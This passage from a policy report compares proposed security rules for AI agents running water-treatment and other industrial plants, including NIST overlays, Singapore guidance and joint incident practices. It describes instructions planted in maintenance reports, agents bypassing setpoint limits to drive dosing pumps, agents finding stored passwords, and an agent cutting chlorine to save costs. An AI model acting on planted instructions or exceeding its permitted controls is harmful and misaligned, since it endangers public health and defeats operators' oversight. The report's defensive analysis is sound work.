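Some of the advice depends on predictive AI having narrow inputs. For example, NIST recommends checking incoming data for hidden system commands, much as software already does to protect databases. If a model expects 50 sensor readings, a command among them is easy to spot. A language-model agent also reads maintenance reports, where "lower the chlorine in district 4" might be an engineer's genuine note or an attacker's planted instruction. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the utility would have to check who wrote the report.

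NIST designed the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Even if the overlays were better worded for agents, an agent could satisfy every control and still choose a poor chlorine level. The outline also assumes a moderate-impact system, but the water supply of a large city might well rate as high-impact. NIST asked reviewers about this assumption and intends to revisit it.

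NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October it still listed the January outline as its latest text. The volume on agents is the last of the five, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. An owner who installs an agent before then can use the outline as a checklist, but will have to add the entries for instructions, tools and memory without official help.

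### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore already has two documents about agents: the Cyber Security Agency's addendum on securing them and a broader governance framework from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that version 1.5 of the framework, published on 20 May 2026, added guidance on access controls, monitoring and human approval for agents in physical spaces such as warehouses and delivery networks. IMDA consulted more than 60 organisations on the update, which also covers the risks of several agents working together, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*.

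IMDA defines agentic AI as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions to achieve a user's goals, and those actions can include controlling devices. The chlorine agent clearly fits this definition. Of the five questions, the framework is most relevant to those about identity and monitoring. Its advice on human approval also helps an owner decide which actions an agent should not take alone.

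Neither the framework nor the addendum is binding. IMDA released version 1.5 ten weeks before the Commissioner of Cybersecurity issued the 2026 Code, but the Code's published key changes do not include a duty to follow either document. A utility that followed both could show an auditor good evidence of care. It would still have to argue that a setpoint within an approved range is not an unauthorised change, because voluntary advice cannot narrow the phrase "all changes" in a binding clause.

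The agency could easily connect the two more firmly by citing the addendum in its promised technical guidance on testing. Auditors assessing an agent would then at least start from the same document. But owners would have to treat parts of the addendum as mandatory in practice, and some would reasonably want to discuss that first.

### A binding directive for federal OT

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, wants binding rules for the operational technology that federal civilian agencies own. According to The Cipher Brief's *The urgent cyber threat that few in Washington understand*, five security suppliers (Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable) launched the Coalition in April 2022 and brought in major makers of industrial equipment. These companies know the equipment well, but they would also sell many of the products that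 agencies would need in order to comply.

On 6 October 2026 the Coalition asked CISA to issue a binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. The directive would require each agency to name a senior official or office responsible for OT security. *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it would also set minimum requirements for asset inventories, network segmentation, remote access, configuration management, incident preparation and recovery.

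The best evidence for the proposal is a review of 22 civilian agencies by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for the US Congress. Only seven agencies had fully met White House requirements to list their networked OT and similar devices. The lists were due in September 2024. Guidance and deadlines had not been enough for the other 15, though a new directive would also need someone to enforce it.

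An agent on one of these networks would need an inventory entry and an approved configuration, like other software. The Coalition's requirements do not specify whether the agent's memory is part of that configuration. They are more useful for deciding who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Greig quotes Michael Garcia, the Coalition's policy director, complaining that OT often falls between an agency's technology office and the staff who manage its buildings. An agent could easily make this worse. At a waterworks, the IT department might maintain the agent's server, the operators might rely on its setpoints, and a supplier might replace its model, each assuming that someone else had tested the result. Naming one person responsible for the agent would take little effort.

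The directive would not apply to a city's waterworks or a private power company, but its supporters expect it to influence them. Louis Eichenbaum, a technology executive at the security company ColorTokens, told Mascellino that private owners could use the federal rules as a model and that suppliers would have clearer expectations to meet. That is plausible for new equipment, since a supplier that built better logging for federal buyers would probably sell the same product to utilities. The directive would do much less for a utility that cannot afford new equipment. CISA declined to comment on the proposal when Greig asked.

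### The Coalition's 18 recommendations

On 17 November the OT Cyber Coalition published a broader report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, addressed to Congress and the administration. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security community. Its 18 recommendations cover stronger basic security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruption.

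Only the second area deals directly with AI that owners run, and that AI looks for attackers rather than operating the plant. The other two areas mostly address attackers who use AI, or outages of any kind. The recommendations therefore offer limited help to the owner of a chlorine agent, which is a legitimate controller rather than a defence tool.

Defensive AI can still affect the process. A program that only alerts staff to suspicious traffic is at level A. If it can also block connections, it might misclassify an unusual but genuine command as an attack and cut the operators' screens off from the pumps. An owner should apply the same five questions to a defensive agent as to one that sets chlorine levels, and should prevent it from blocking safety-critical connections.

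The Coalition's work on resilience is relevant to every agent that controls a plant. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The chlorine agent's usual fallback is a conventional controller, which is much easier to sustain than manual operation. But if an attacker had used the agent to reach the SCADA system, the utility might have to disconnect that system too. It would then need enough trained people to adjust pumps and valves by hand for days.

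### Incident practices for agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, so they may apply to a utility that uses one.

The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. One of their examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation. An agent managing chlorine dosing would meet the definition if it bypassed its setpoint account and ran the dosing pump directly.

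If an attacker had planted an instruction to do this in a maintenance report, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so they would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The pump would behave the same way in both cases, so the utility can tell them apart only if it has kept what the agent read. This is another reason to store the agent's inputs as well as its setpoints. An agent that holds chlorine at 0.6 mg/L all summer is harder to classify because it breaks no explicit limit. The definition also covers implicit policies, so the utility could argue that the agent ignored an obvious rule against putting savings ahead of customers' health.

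NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Plant engineers do not usually expect this of software they installed themselves. If an old file on the agent's server contains an engineer's password, the utility should assume the agent may find and use it. The utility should search for such files before the agent starts work, and restrict the agent's network connections to an approved list.

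The agencies also recommend that organisations test their controls with both people and AI before using them, but use AI testers only where an unexpected action could not harm a critical system. A waterworks would therefore need a test rig or a simulator, because an AI tester that found a real weakness in the live dosing system might exploit it. The agencies list AI testing of critical systems as an area for future work, so owners have little detailed advice for now.

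Two other practices need adapting for a plant:

- The agencies recommend single-use computing environments where possible. Chlorine dosing never finishes, but the utility could start a fresh copy of the agent each day and pass on only notes that an engineer has reviewed. Vaid's experiments on cheating support this approach.
- The agencies want a quick way to block or terminate an agent. In a waterworks, that mechanism also has to return the setpoint to 1.0 mg/L.

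The later stages cover evidence, recovery and reporting. Before an organisation restarts an agent, it should verify and strengthen the containment. For the waterworks, a week of good water samples would not be enough, because they could not show whether the agent still had access to the dosing pump. The practices also include notifying affected parties and the government, but a European utility would still have to meet its legal reporting deadlines.

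### What a small utility would pay

The table compares the proposals from the point of view of a small utility that wants to run the chlorine agent. The kinds of work listed for each proposal are estimates.

| Proposal | Which of the five questions it helps with | Whom it would bind | Main cost to a small utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control overlays | Assets, changes, identity and monitoring | No private owner | Staff time to record and analyse each new model |
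| Singapore's agent guidance | Identity and monitoring | Nobody | Staff time, and more if auditors come to expect it |
| Directive for federal OT | Assets, changes and responsibility | US federal civilian agencies | Nothing directly |
| The Coalition's 18 recommendations | None directly for an agent that runs a plant | Nobody, unless lawmakers act on them | Depends on the new rules and funding |
| Incident practices | Identity, monitoring and responsibility | Nobody | Drills, logs and tests |

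Suppose, for illustration, that a utility with 60 employees adopts these voluntary measures. It needs two working days to analyse and test each model update, half a day each month to review the agent's memory, and one day a year for a drill with six people. With three updates a year, that makes 18 working days. At $600 a day, the agent would cost $10,800 a year in staff time alone. Monthly updates would double the total to 36 days and $21,600.

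The agent might save less than it costs to check. If the utility spends $200,000 a year on electricity for pumping and the agent cuts that by 5%, the utility saves $10,000, which is less than the cost of checking the agent even with only three updates a year. A city utility that spends $5 million would save $250,000 at the same rate, and much of the checking would take about as long. Careful rules therefore favour large owners, even if every owner has the same duties.

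A supplier could reduce the difference by running the general tests, such as those for planted instructions, once for all its customers. Each utility would still have to test the model on its own pipes and weather. The IT Nerd reports that the Coalition also recommends better cybersecurity funding for owners with few resources. Funding makes sense for basic protections that every utility needs, but it is harder to justify for an agent whose benefits do not cover the cost of supervising it. A small utility in that position should probably keep its conventional controller.

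### Duplicate rules

Owners already deal with overlapping requirements, and new ones for agents could add to them. *A Unified Approach to OT Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out the Coalition's preferred alternative, one international standard for all industries instead of separate mandates for each sector, and presents IEC 62443 as a leading example. Under a single standard, a company that owned both a power plant and a waterworks could keep one kind of record for all its agents, and a supplier would not have to prepare different evidence for each regulator.

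This is a strong argument for a common record but a weaker one for common limits. A bad switching command can overload a power line within minutes, while a low chlorine dose may take hours to reach the most distant tap. The owners of the power and water systems therefore need different tests and fallbacks, even if they record the model and instructions in the same way. IEC 62443 would also need its own addition to cover an agent's memory.

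The new proposals involve less duplication than their number suggests. NIST's overlays build on controls that many organisations already use. The incident practices refer throughout to elements of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so an owner who follows that framework can see where each practice belongs. Garcia says the proposed federal directive would build on requirements that agencies already have. Duplication is a greater risk later, if several regulators turn the same voluntary advice into slightly different rules.

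### Weak basic security and old equipment

A more serious objection is that many owners have not finished basic security work, and a rule about an agent's memory is of little use to an owner that cannot list its controllers. Robert M. Lee of Dragos warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they monitor their operational networks, while state-backed attackers are already mapping control loops. His company sells such monitoring, but the federal audit supports the general point.

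Even a complete list may not help much by itself. John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, told Mascellino that the Coalition's October proposal lacked remediation, so agencies would discover thousands of weak devices and then face a backlog of repairs. The Coalition's priorities included changing default passwords, but not patching or firmware updates. Eichenbaum replied that many industrial devices cannot take patches quickly without disrupting operations, so owners also need barriers that stop an intruder from moving between them. Each is right about some equipment, since a server that hosts an agent is usually easy to patch but a 15-year-old pump controller may not be.

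John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, also raises an objection based on old equipment. He told The IT Nerd that the advice in reports like the Coalition's is excellent but comes 15 or 20 years late. Owners cannot easily replace many of these systems, and sometimes cannot even isolate them without disrupting an essential service. Instead, they keep the systems running with a complicated set of workarounds that standards writers often overlook.

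This argument is convincing for rules that apply to every device in a plant, but much less so for rules about agents, because no utility has to connect an agent to an old controller. If the controller cannot reject a setpoint outside the approved range, the utility can put a newer device in front of it, keep the agent at level B, or do without the agent. A regulator could also make the basics a condition of level C, for instance by requiring a complete inventory and separate accounts before an agent may write to the plant. Owners without agents would have nothing extra to do, and the others would have a good reason to finish work they had postponed.

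### Rules that take years to write

If NIST finishes its overlays at the end of 2027, they will have taken 28 months from the first concept paper, much less than the ten years that NERC's virtual machine project took. A supplier with monthly updates could release 28 versions of its model in those 28 months, but the overlays need not become outdated with each one. For example, a requirement to rerun last summer's data before an update works equally well for any version.

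Lists of attacks and recommended tests go out of date sooner, but agencies can revise them quickly if they keep them in voluntary guidance. The incident practices, for example, appeared in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, nobody has to follow these practices, and the industry has not voted on them as it votes on NERC's standards. A regulator could put the duty to test each new model in a binding code and the current list of tests in guidance that it updates every few months. Owners would have some reason to object if the tests changed faster than they could carry them out, so each new list would need a fixed transition period.
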